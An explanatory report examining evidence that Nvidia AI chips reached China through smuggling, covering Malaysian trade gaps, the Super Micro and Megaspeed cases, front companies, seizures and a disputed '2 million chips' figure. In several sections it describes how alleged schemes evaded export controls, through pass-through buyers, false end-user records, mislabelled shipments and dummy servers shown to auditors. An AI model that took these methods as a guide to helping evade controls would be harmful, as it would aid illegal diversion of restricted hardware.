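Smuggling could produce this pattern because the exporter has more to hide than the importer. An honest export declaration would leave a record for US investigators to find, so a smuggler might declare the servers as something else. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the shipment was labeled as electric components. Selling US-restricted chips isn't illegal in China, as Epoch AI notes, so the importer has less reason to lie to Chinese customs.

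One can convert the gap into a number of chips using the prices in Epoch AI's April 2026 report on smuggling, which lists the value and number of chips in several cases. Each price is what the server maker charged divided by the number of GPUs, so it includes the rest of the server. Smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times as much, according to the report.

| Price per chip | Basis | Chips in $3.2 billion | Share of 275,000 |
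|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | Epoch AI's cases involving H100s | 128,000 | 47% |
| $31,000–34,000 | Epoch AI's two largest cases, mostly Blackwell by value or number | 94,000–102,000 | 34–37% |
| $47,000–68,000 | The same two cases at resale prices | 47,000–68,000 | 17–25% |
| $70,000 | DePue's price, from the ByteDance project | 46,000 | 17% |

The chip count depends on the price declared on the Chinese customs form. It would be too high if the importer declared what it had paid a smuggler, and too low if it declared a low value to save tax.

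On these figures, the gap could account for between a sixth and almost half of the accelerators imported to Malaysia. Even at the high end, more than half would have stayed in Malaysia or gone to countries other than China. The high end is also well below Epoch AI's central estimate of about 466,000 chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

### Could lawful trade explain the gap?

Juniewicz is right to say only that the pattern is "consistent with" smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that import and export records never match exactly, even for trade between Taiwan and the United States.

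China's total is more than six times Malaysia's, a gap far too large to be explained by differences in valuation. Countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not exports, which tends to make import values a few percent higher.

Timing can't explain much of the gap either. Some servers that left Malaysia in December 2023 would have reached China in January 2024, so only China would have counted them within the two years. But China's imports averaged about $160 million a month over the period, so even if only China counted a full month's trade, that would account for just 5% of the gap.

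Free zones are a more plausible explanation for why the records disagree. Companies can store or repack goods in these areas without formally importing them, and a country's trade statistics may exclude goods that only pass through. Servers could then go from Taiwan to a Malaysian free zone and on to China without appearing as Malaysian exports, even if nobody made a false declaration. The trade would still be unlawful if the servers contained restricted chips.

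The most serious innocent explanation is that countries record the origin and destination of goods differently. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country to which it ships them. Suppose that Malaysia follows the same rule as Taiwan, and that a factory in Johor sells ordinary servers to a distributor in Singapore, which sells them to a customer in Shanghai. Malaysia would record exports to Singapore and China would record imports from Malaysia, so the kind of gap that Juniewicz found would appear even though no one had broken the law.

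Researchers could help test this by comparing Malaysia's exports to Singapore and Hong Kong with the imports and re-exports recorded there. If the missing $3.2 billion appeared in those records as declared servers, the case for smuggling would be much weaker.

Lawful sales could make up part of the $3.8 billion, because the product category that Nanos and colleagues examined includes general-purpose servers that anyone may sell to China. Some AI servers might also have been legal, because until April 2025 Nvidia could sell China the H20, a weakened Hopper chip designed to comply with the export rules, without a license. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the ban, and Malaysian factories could have built some of the servers for those chips.

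Dividing a shipment's value by the number of machines in it can distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues found averages of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit in trade through Malaysia and Indonesia, higher than for servers going to the United States. An ordinary server costs a small fraction of that, while an eight-GPU Blackwell server would cost about $400,000 at $50,000 a chip. They conclude that a meaningful share of this trade must be AI hardware, and put its value at $11 billion or more in 2026.

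Licensed sales can't account for $11 billion. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have reached China under the relaxed rules, and even at a generous $50,000 each, they would be worth $2 billion.

However, the average value per unit rose sharply only in 2026, after the two years that Juniewicz studied. This rise is good evidence that expensive AI servers are moving through Southeast Asia now, but not that they accounted for the $3.2 billion gap in 2024 and 2025. If anything, the lower averages in those years suggest that ordinary servers or cheaper AI servers made up more of the trade then.

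The gap could also understate smuggling. If China records servers by where they were made, a server built in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia should appear in Chinese records as an import from Taiwan, so Juniewicz's $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia would not include it. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China. That difference would include Taiwanese servers that traveled through Malaysia or any other country.

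## How do middlemen get restricted chips into China?

Middlemen buy chips for a Chinese customer while telling the seller that a company elsewhere will use them. Trade statistics like the ones Juniewicz compared can show that two countries' records of server shipments don't match, but not who moved the missing servers or which chips they held. Prosecutors and customs officers have supplied some of those details in a few cases. In the largest, US prosecutors allege that people connected to the server maker Super Micro diverted Nvidia servers to China, some containing Blackwell chips.

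Middlemen rely on a pass-through company, which buys chips in its own name for a hidden end user. They prepare paperwork that names this company, or another firm outside China, as the end user. Brokers then send the chips through a third country (transshipment), often under a false description, and resellers deliver them in China. The final customer may be several sales away from whoever placed the order.

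The markup on smuggled chips is large enough for everyone along this chain to make money. "The money is just too good," Greg Thomas, whose firm monitors gray markets in chips, told Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send Super Micro's servers to China without a license: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives the prosecutors' account and states that every fact in it is an allegation.

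The pass-through company in this case is "Company-1", which prosecutors identify only as a firm based in Southeast Asia. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told Company-1's executives which servers to order. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To get the orders approved inside Super Micro, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly produced false records showing that Company-1 would use the servers itself.

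Prosecutors allege that the defendants used thousands of "dummy" servers to hide from inspectors that the real ones had already gone to China. They allegedly set out these non-working replicas in a warehouse for Super Micro's auditors in August 2025. They allegedly reused some of them for a US Commerce Department inspection, and security cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, but prosecutors have not alleged that all of them reached China. They allege that at least $510 million of goods were diverted in about three weeks, between late April and mid-May 2025. That equals almost five months of Company-1's purchases, which averaged a little over $100 million a month.

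The rush may have happened because the scheme grew more brazen over time, as prosecutors describe it, or because of the AI Diffusion Rule's 15 May deadline. The deadline may also have driven that spring's surge in Malaysian imports, but nobody has shown that it motivated Company-1.

### How many of the chips were Blackwells?

Fortune (2026) reported in March that prosecutors say the servers held H200 and B200 chips. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, the $510 million worth of diverted servers included both types. Both chips needed a license at the time of the alleged shipments.

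The public figures don't include a count of either type. The head of the FBI's New York office spoke of "hundreds of servers", but hundreds would account for even the $510 million only if each server cost more than half a million dollars. At about $400,000 for an eight-GPU Blackwell server, $510 million would buy about 1,275.

Epoch AI's data allow a rough guess at the mix. The largest case on its list seems to be this one, with about $2.5 billion of servers and 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. The average chip therefore counts as 1.76 H100s. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, and a B200 is about 2.5 times as fast. If *b* is the share of B200s and there were no other types:

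(1 − *b*) × 1 + *b* × 2.5 = 1.76  
*b* ≈ 0.51

About half of the chips, roughly 40,000, would then have been B200s. This figure probably reflects Epoch AI's assumption about the mix, since no official count is public. It also covers everything Company-1 bought, including any servers that never went to China.

The $510 million alone would have bought about 7,300 chips at DePue's price of $70,000 each, or about 16,000 at the price implied by Epoch AI's figures. If half were B200s, China would have received at least 3,600 of them in three weeks. That would exceed the total of 1,500 to 2,100 GPUs in DePue's best estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, the two models whose fingerprint matches the B200 or B300. The servers allegedly left for China at least eight months before DeepSeek needed its Blackwells, so the timing would also work.

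But nothing in the charges connects any of these servers to DeepSeek or MiniMax. The charges also don't explain the other four Blackwell models, which show the pattern of the GB200 or GB300.

### Where the case stands

Sun is the only defendant who has pleaded guilty. On 8 October 2026 he admitted to four conspiracy counts: violating export controls, smuggling goods, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported the plea from a court filing. According to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023. BIS stopped Chinese companies from buying the chips through foreign subsidiaries that month.

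The plea makes it much harder to argue that prosecutors invented the whole scheme, but it doesn't prove what Liaw or Chang did or confirm every sum in the indictment. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to begin in November 2026. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the trial has moved to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defense.

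On 8 December 2026 prosecutors announced a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and adds a third defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), they accuse him of conspiring with Liaw and Chang, including on behalf of Megaspeed. Shao runs a Chinese electronics company, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*. Prosecutors allege that he financed the purchases, coordinated shipments and used his companies to hide the real customers, some of whom had ties to the Chinese military. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reported that he and Chang are at large.

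According to the new allegations, the server maker's compliance staff put a hold on a customer, Megaspeed, around late February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and texted Sun that Megaspeed was the real buyer. The fullest account is Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a digest written with AI tools from official and press reports.

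In July 2025 Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order another 256 servers quickly. With eight GPUs each, they would have held 2,048 chips, about as many as DePue estimates for the clusters used in the largest Blackwell runs. Inquisitr's account doesn't establish whether Shao placed the order or what chips the servers would have contained.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which said in March that it was cooperating with the investigation and that the defendants' conduct broke its policies. If the allegations are true, one of the company's founders was helping to run a scheme that its compliance staff were trying to detect.

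### Other front companies and false buyers

Compliance checks worked better when the people placing the orders were outsiders. In another case from March 2026, prosecutors accused Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of trying to buy servers from a California company for customers in China. They allegedly used the names of Thai companies as the purchasers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. (Prosecutors call the California seller "Company-1", but it has nothing to do with the Company-1 that bought from Super Micro.)

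English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, 600 of them with chips that needed an export license for China. Gerut reports that one company's compliance controls stopped the order, and that an attempt to buy 500 more also failed. In one of the messages in evidence, Zheng allegedly responded to Kelly's draft of a pitch to potential partners with "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." The group discussed A100s, A800s and H100s, which are all older than Blackwell.

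A front company can also be in the United States, where a domestic buyer generally needs no export license until it sends the chips abroad. In a Florida case, prosecutors alleged that two men used a fake real estate company in Tampa to ship chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Prosecutors said 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two other shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s.

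In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China from their company in El Monte, California. The goods allegedly went through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In November 2026 CBS News investigated two Chinese-owned buyers in California as other potential weak points. Chinese ownership alone isn't evidence that an American company is smuggling chips; that depends on where its chips went.

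### What C4ADS found in public records

Criminal cases cover only the schemes that investigators have detected. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks, looked for others in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registrations. Its study, *Covert Compute*, identifies three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China.

In one route, universities and research institutions buy the chips directly. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. The chips came through companies without credentials, as part of much larger contracts worth millions of dollars each. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported similar purchases by universities that the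 US has blacklisted. Yang's report may draw on the same records, so it is not necessarily independent confirmation.

These purchases show the end of the route, where a domestic supplier delivers chips that someone else has already brought into the country. The chips averaged about $30,000 each. That is closer to the $25,000 that server makers charged for H100s in Epoch AI's cases than to the $47,000–68,000 resale price implied by its mostly Blackwell cases, so many of the 56 chips were probably older types. All 56 would fill only seven ordinary AI servers, far short of the 200 GPUs at the bottom of DePue's range for MiniMax-M3.

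C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, an average of about $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of a single server. The remaining pathway is opaque corporate ownership. The study's example is Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of goods from 2022 to 2025, though C4ADS does not present that figure as a total for smuggled goods.

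The organization thinks its findings "almost certainly understate" the real volume. The government records cover only about six months, and the organization counted chips only where a document explicitly mentioned them. Its count would miss a server that a smuggler described as an electrical component. The study is therefore better evidence of smuggling methods than of volume. The shipments and university purchases it found total $15.1 million, about 3% of the value that prosecutors say went to China in three weeks of the Super Micro scheme.

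### The seizures in Malaysia and the charges in Singapore

Malaysian customs officers have caught servers declared as components. On 5 June 2026, in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport, they found 72 server units with advanced AI chips, worth 52.9 million ringgit (about US$13 million) and declared as "computer components". On 15 October they found another 30 servers in the same zone, worth about $12.2 million and declared as electric components.

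In both cases, officials said the servers were headed to another Asian country without the permit Malaysia has required since 2025. They would not name the country or say which chips were inside. The seizures don't prove that the servers were going to China, though it is an obvious suspect. Fortune reported in October that customs officers had linked both shipments to a syndicate they believe was behind five smuggling attempts.

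The values are weak evidence of what the hardware was. The June units averaged about $180,000, less than the $227,000 average for the servers in the Thai case, whose restricted chips were Hopper or older. The October servers averaged about $407,000, close to the price of an eight-GPU Blackwell server. But a Hopper server with a large smuggler's markup could cost as much, and a "server unit" in June may not have been a complete machine.

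The seizures also suggest a possible explanation for the missing $3.2 billion that Juniewicz found, because servers that pass through a free zone may not appear in Malaysia's trade statistics. But the two shipments were worth only about $25 million together, less than 1% of the gap, and came after the period the gap covers.

Singapore's authorities charged another executive, a Chinese national, over questionable purchases of 917 servers that "may contain" Nvidia accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The article's headline calls the servers smuggled, which goes further than its description of the charges. If all 917 were AI servers with eight GPUs each, they would hold 7,336 GPUs.

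The table shows how much is known about the chips and their destination in each case. The entries for criminal cases describe prosecutors' allegations.

| Case | Goods | Chip type | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | At least $510 million of servers diverted | H200 and B200 | China |
| Thai buyers | Orders for 750 and 500 servers, both failed | A100, A800 and H100 | China |
| Florida front company | 400 chips shipped | A100 | China |
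| University purchases | At least 56 chips | Restricted Nvidia types, counted together | Universities and institutes in China |
| C4ADS's shipments | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million | Restricted Nvidia types, counted together | Hong Kong and mainland China |
| Malaysia, June 2026 | 72 server units | Undisclosed | Undisclosed Asian country |
| Malaysia, October 2026 | 30 servers | Undisclosed | Undisclosed Asian country |
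| Singapore | 917 servers | Possibly Nvidia, type unclear | Unclear |

Only the Super Micro case clearly involves Blackwell chips, but other smugglers may have handled them too. David Rybicki, a lawyer who handles export cases, told Gerut that most investigations take years, and that those now under way may not lead to charges for several more. Many of the court cases so far concern chips bought in 2023 or 2024, when few Blackwells were available.

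### The "$12 billion supply network"

These cases don't add up to the "$12 Billion Supply Network" in Outlook India's headline. The two largest sums, the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent and the $4.6 billion that Megaspeed imported, total $7.1 billion and may overlap. Both also include hardware that may have stayed outside China. The seizures and C4ADS's smaller findings would add only about $40 million.

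The closest published figure comes from Nanos and colleagues, who estimated that at least $11 billion of AI hardware would pass through Southeast Asia to China in 2026, but did not attribute it to a single network. The source of the $12 billion figure remains unclear, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the value of chips that prosecutors have traced to China.

### Nvidia's position

Prosecutors allege that half a billion dollars' worth of servers left for China in the few weeks before Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of the company's AI chips. The people running the scheme were allegedly deceiving Super Micro's own auditors, so Huang may not have known about the shipments, and the lack of evidence at the time was a poor guide to whether chips were being diverted.

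Nvidia's later statements are more guarded. A spokesperson told Gerut in May 2026 that "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure", because systems are becoming larger and more complex and Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted ones. This argument is stronger for a GB200 rack, with its 72 linked GPUs, than for the separate servers that Company-1 allegedly repacked in unmarked boxes. A lab with good engineers and no legal way to own the chips might also accept these disadvantages.

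In December 2026 Huang told US senators that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to find out whether Megaspeed had. He also testified that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from a "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Prosecutors have not accused Huang or Nvidia of taking part in the Super Micro scheme.

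Huang's phrase fits the path of the goods in that case. Nvidia sold to Super Micro, Super Micro sold to Company-1, and the buyers in China came next. But the alleged organizers were much closer to Nvidia than those buyers were, because Liaw and Chang worked for Super Micro.

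## What is known about Megaspeed and the Blackwell chips reported in China?

Megaspeed, the Singapore company named in the December indictment, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. Nvidia counted about 50,000 fewer at Megaspeed's data centers, and nobody has publicly shown where the rest are. In November 2026 journalists found records of Blackwell equipment at a Shanghai data center with ties to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. The records cover far fewer than 50,000 chips, and no published evidence connects the equipment to any of the four labs in DePue's findings.

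Megaspeed could belong to either route, rental or diversion. It rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, and its tenants include Alibaba, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. Such rentals were generally lawful at the time, but sending the chips on to China would have been diversion. A company could do both, and having a working data center with real tenants would help it convincingly justify ordering more hardware than it meant to install.

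Alibaba owns a large stake in Ant Group, one of the four labs, so Alibaba's lease is the closest known connection between Megaspeed and DePue's findings. But nobody has reported that Ant used Megaspeed's chips, and the newest Alibaba models that DePue could read match Hopper.

### Who owns Megaspeed?

Megaspeed's purchases could have been unlawful even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia, because the 2023 rule on buyers with Chinese parent companies applies worldwide.

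Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. Tom's Hardware describes 7Road as backed by state investors, while US senator Cotton (2025) called it government-owned in a letter to the commerce secretary. 7Road sold the subsidiary in 2023 to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, who is also known as Huang Le and is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. In November 2023, her company sold Megaspeed to a shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who later became Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days later, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

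The sale to Tan came within weeks of that rule. The timing could be a coincidence, but the sale gave Megaspeed a Singaporean owner on paper just when ownership began to matter. Alice Huang was still chief executive when US agents interviewed her in June 2025, and Singapore's government has described her as one of the company's "key controllers". C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

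Nvidia says Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and operates entirely outside China. That could be true even if Alice Huang controlled the company, because control doesn't require owning shares. It is unclear whether her control alone would have triggered the license requirement, which depends on where a company or its parent has its headquarters.

Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, but by November 2025 it had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 800 times as much. Someone else must have provided most of the money. Megaspeed could have raised it by borrowing against a long lease to a tenant as large as Alibaba, or by asking that tenant to pay in advance. The source may also have been illicit, because prosecutors in the December indictment accuse Shuwei Shao of financing server purchases in a scheme that involved Megaspeed.

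### The gap of 50,000 GPUs

The import total comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, and more than half of the chips were Blackwells. The lower number comes from Nvidia's inspections. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Nvidia had cataloged servers and racks owned by Megaspeed "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs".

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

Epoch AI values the missing chips at about $1.7 billion, the cost of 50,000 chips at the average price of Megaspeed's imports, roughly $34,000. It assumes that 80% of them were B200s. If so, 40,000 Blackwells are unaccounted for, more than four times the upper end of DePue's best estimates for all five training runs, 9,250 GPUs.

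Diversion is an obvious explanation for a gap this large, but there are several others:

- Some chips may have been in transit or still in boxes when Nvidia counted. Megaspeed's imports averaged about 4,250 chips a month between its split from 7Road and November 2025, so 50,000 is nearly a year's worth. A delay could explain the whole gap only if very large shipments arrived late in the period.
- The import total could count some chips twice. If Megaspeed moved a server from Malaysia to Indonesia, both countries could have recorded it as an import.
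- Nvidia's figure covers hardware that Megaspeed owned. Chips that it had resold to another company in Southeast Asia would be missing from the count even if they never went near China.
- Nvidia's inspectors may not have visited every site.

Of these explanations, it seems least likely that inspectors overlooked a lot of working servers, because Bloomberg also found a discrepancy between the imports and Megaspeed's data center infrastructure. That discrepancy would still be consistent with chips being in storage or resold elsewhere. Bloomberg found no clear evidence that Megaspeed had illegally sent chips to China.

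The gap could also be understated. If a Japanese company ordered servers on Megaspeed's behalf, as the December indictment alleges, those servers might not appear under Megaspeed's name in customs records.

Because of the uncertainty, Epoch AI's estimate of what Megaspeed diverted goes as low as zero, whereas for the Super Micro case, where prosecutors have brought charges, it assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion of servers went to China. But Epoch AI's list of allegations includes all 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips, equivalent to 111,000 H100s. That is 39% of the list's total of 282,000 H100 equivalents, so the widely quoted figure of almost 300,000 depends heavily on a gap that may have an innocent explanation.

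The gap has probably become harder to check since Nvidia's count. Tom's Hardware reported that Bridge Data Centres, Bain Capital's data center business, removed Megaspeed as a tenant in 2026, so any servers Megaspeed kept there would have had to move or change owners.

### The Blackwell rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell equipment at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. Its reporters relied on loan documents that the companies' lenders had filed with Chinese regulators. No one has publicly reported an in-person inspection of the machines.

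The strongest evidence is the serial number of a GB300 NVL72 rack that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao pledged as security for a loan. The loan filing included the number, and reporters looked it up in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte had built the rack, according to Stan's *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (2026). A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, has a parent in Tokyo and borrowed from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. The table combines Stan's account with Bloomberg's story as published in The Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

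| Company | Hardware in the filings | GPUs | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Shuoyao | One GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | 96 million yuan ($14 million), documents filed November 2026 |
| Shanghai Kezhan | A GB200 server | Not given | 90 million yuan, late 2025 |
| Shanghai Kezhan | 32 servers with H200s | About 256, at eight per server | Listed with the GB200 server |

Both Blackwell types match the fingerprint of four of DePue's six models, but there are too few chips to explain any of the training runs. Even if Kezhan's "server" was a full rack of 72, the two companies would have 144 Blackwells between them, fewer than the 200 at the bottom of DePue's range for the smallest run. The filing with the rack's serial number also dates from after the release of all six models, although the rack could have been in Shanghai for months by then.

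There may be much more hardware at the site. According to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), Reuters had reported a few days earlier that companies linked to Alice Huang had pledged up to $270 million of AI computing equipment to lenders, much of it registered at the same data center. At $70,000 each, $270 million would buy about 3,900 Blackwells, or half as many if smugglers doubled the price. Either number could support a run the size of Kimi K3's. But Kezhan's filing shows that some of the equipment at the site is older, and borrowers have an incentive to overstate the value of their collateral.

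Shuoyao's $14 million loan is surprisingly large, since a rack of 72 chips would cost about $5 million at DePue's price and $10 million at double that. The company probably pledged other assets along with the rack, or persuaded the bank that the rack was worth far more than it would cost outside China.

### How the rack may have reached China

The rack seems to have gone through Malaysia. TechSpot reports that Gigabyte matched the serial number to a system it shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, but AFP's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) reported that the company was still investigating whether it was the same rack. If it was, the 72 chips were probably among the 275,000 accelerators that Epoch AI counted as imports to Malaysia, which would mean that at least a few of those ended up in China.

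Gigabyte would not name the customer or say whether Megaspeed had ever been a customer. Shipping records reviewed by Reuters show that a Gigabyte unit supplied Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, but they don't establish who bought this rack. Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

Gigabyte had required its customers to promise in writing not to divert servers. It also told them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies, which was stricter than what US law generally required when Gigabyte shipped the rack. Neither measure would have stopped a buyer who was willing to lie. The systems' size would not rule out smuggling either, although Jensen Huang once claimed they were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, about as much as a car, and cars are often smuggled.

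### What the investigators have found

The US inquiry began in 2024, well before the scandal, after the Department of Commerce noticed suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025, Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

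On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. Their suppliers now need a license for anything covered by US export law, and BIS will refuse licenses by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but it did not assert that any diversion had happened, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Officials can list a company on much weaker evidence than a conviction requires, so the listing shows that they take the suspicion seriously but adds little to the public evidence for it.

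Apex Enterprise Solutions, another company on the list, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and promised to challenge the decision.

Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025, including for possible "false declarations in relation to the purchase of servers", according to Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). The authorities questioned Alice Huang and withheld her passport. They suspected she had given inaccurate information to play down her role, but concluded there was not enough evidence that she had committed a crime. The investigation of the company was still open in late November 2026.

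Malaysian authorities are looking into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported AI hardware, Tom's Hardware reported on 13 November. Export records and interviews with freight companies could help show whether the missing chips left the country.

### The replies from Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed denies breaking the law. It told the Associated Press that media claims about its business "are not supported by verifiable evidence", and that Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025. It did not respond to specific allegations. The company has hired outside lawyers to run an internal investigation and announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted GPUs. The dispute is about whether Megaspeed's imports match its inventory. An audit could settle it if every imported chip's serial number were matched to a machine that an outsider could inspect, but a new total from the company would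 not be enough.

Nvidia's defense depends on its own inspections. In December 2025 it said that it had visited Megaspeed's data centers several times, that all the chips were accounted for and that it had found no evidence of diversion. It did not mention that it had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list six months earlier, which the US government disclosed in November 2026. The two positions are compatible, because a company can reasonably stop selling to a customer over a suspicion it can't confirm, but anyone relying on Nvidia's assurance would have wanted to know about the list.

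The ban may not have cut off Megaspeed's supply. According to TechSpot, records that Reuters reviewed show that the Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026. Server makers such as Gigabyte sell finished machines containing Nvidia's chips, so a company can still get the chips even if Nvidia refuses to deal with it.

Jensen Huang repeated the defense in an interview on 29 October 2026. "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," he said, as quoted in *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). But counting deployed chips would not show what happened to any that Megaspeed never installed.

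Huang resigned in November after admitting to several affairs, including one with Alice Huang, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. The New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether she was a Chinese agent trying to evade the chip controls, which remains unproven. The relationship is not evidence that either of them arranged smuggling, but it makes Nvidia's assurances about Megaspeed less independent than they first appeared and strengthens the case for an outside count.

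In May 2025, Jensen Huang denied any diversion. When he testified to the Senate on 3 December, he still had no evidence against Megaspeed but said he now believed that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Prosecutors announced the charges against Shao five days later, but neither Megaspeed nor Alice Huang is a defendant in that case.

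## Did 2 million advanced chips reach China through hidden buyers?

Two million advanced chips probably did not reach China through hidden buyers by the end of 2025, the period the claim covers. News coverage credited the figure to Epoch AI, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by then, or about 466,000 physical chips. Two million exceeds the upper ends of its 90% ranges, which are 1.6 million H100-equivalents and 1.09 million chips. The figure does match Epoch AI's estimate of all the AI computing power in China, smuggled or not, so somebody may have confused the two, though Epoch AI's publications don't settle whether that happened.

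### Where the figure came from

*Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, credits Epoch AI with an estimate that about 2 million advanced chips reached China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes meant to hide their destination. The article came out on 16 November 2026 and seems to be a translation of TechCrunch's story from three days earlier, since its headline is close to the English one that Owen lists and its picture comes from TechCrunch's website. A translation error could have produced the 2 million figure, but the same article gives the Malaysian estimate of 275,000 correctly.

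The sentence links to Juniewicz's study of Malaysian trade, whose main result is a dollar figure of more than $3 billion. If that bought 2 million chips, each would have cost about $1,600. Server makers charged around $25,000 per H100 in the smuggling cases on Epoch AI's list, so the 2 million figure can't be based on the linked study.

Epoch AI may have made a newer estimate of smuggling, but there is no sign of one. *Geopolitics of AI*, its list of work on the subject, includes no smuggling total published after the report of 29 April 2026. Juniewicz wrote that report and the Malaysian study published on 17 September.

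### What the 2 million may really count

In April, Epoch AI wrote that 660,000 H100e would be roughly a third of China's total computing power, which makes the total about 2 million H100e. Its later work on chip imports leads to a similar number. Epoch AI found that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself. The April report equates 660,000 H100e with about 3% of the world's stock, so the stock was about 22 million:

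660,000 ÷ 3% = 22 million H100e  
22 million × 10% = 2.2 million H100e

The periods may not match exactly, since the import data could run into 2026, but both calculations give a total of about 2 million H100e for legal imports, Chinese-made chips and smuggled chips. A journalist who reported this as 2 million smuggled chips would have mistaken H100-equivalents for a count of chips and overlooked the legal and domestic supply.

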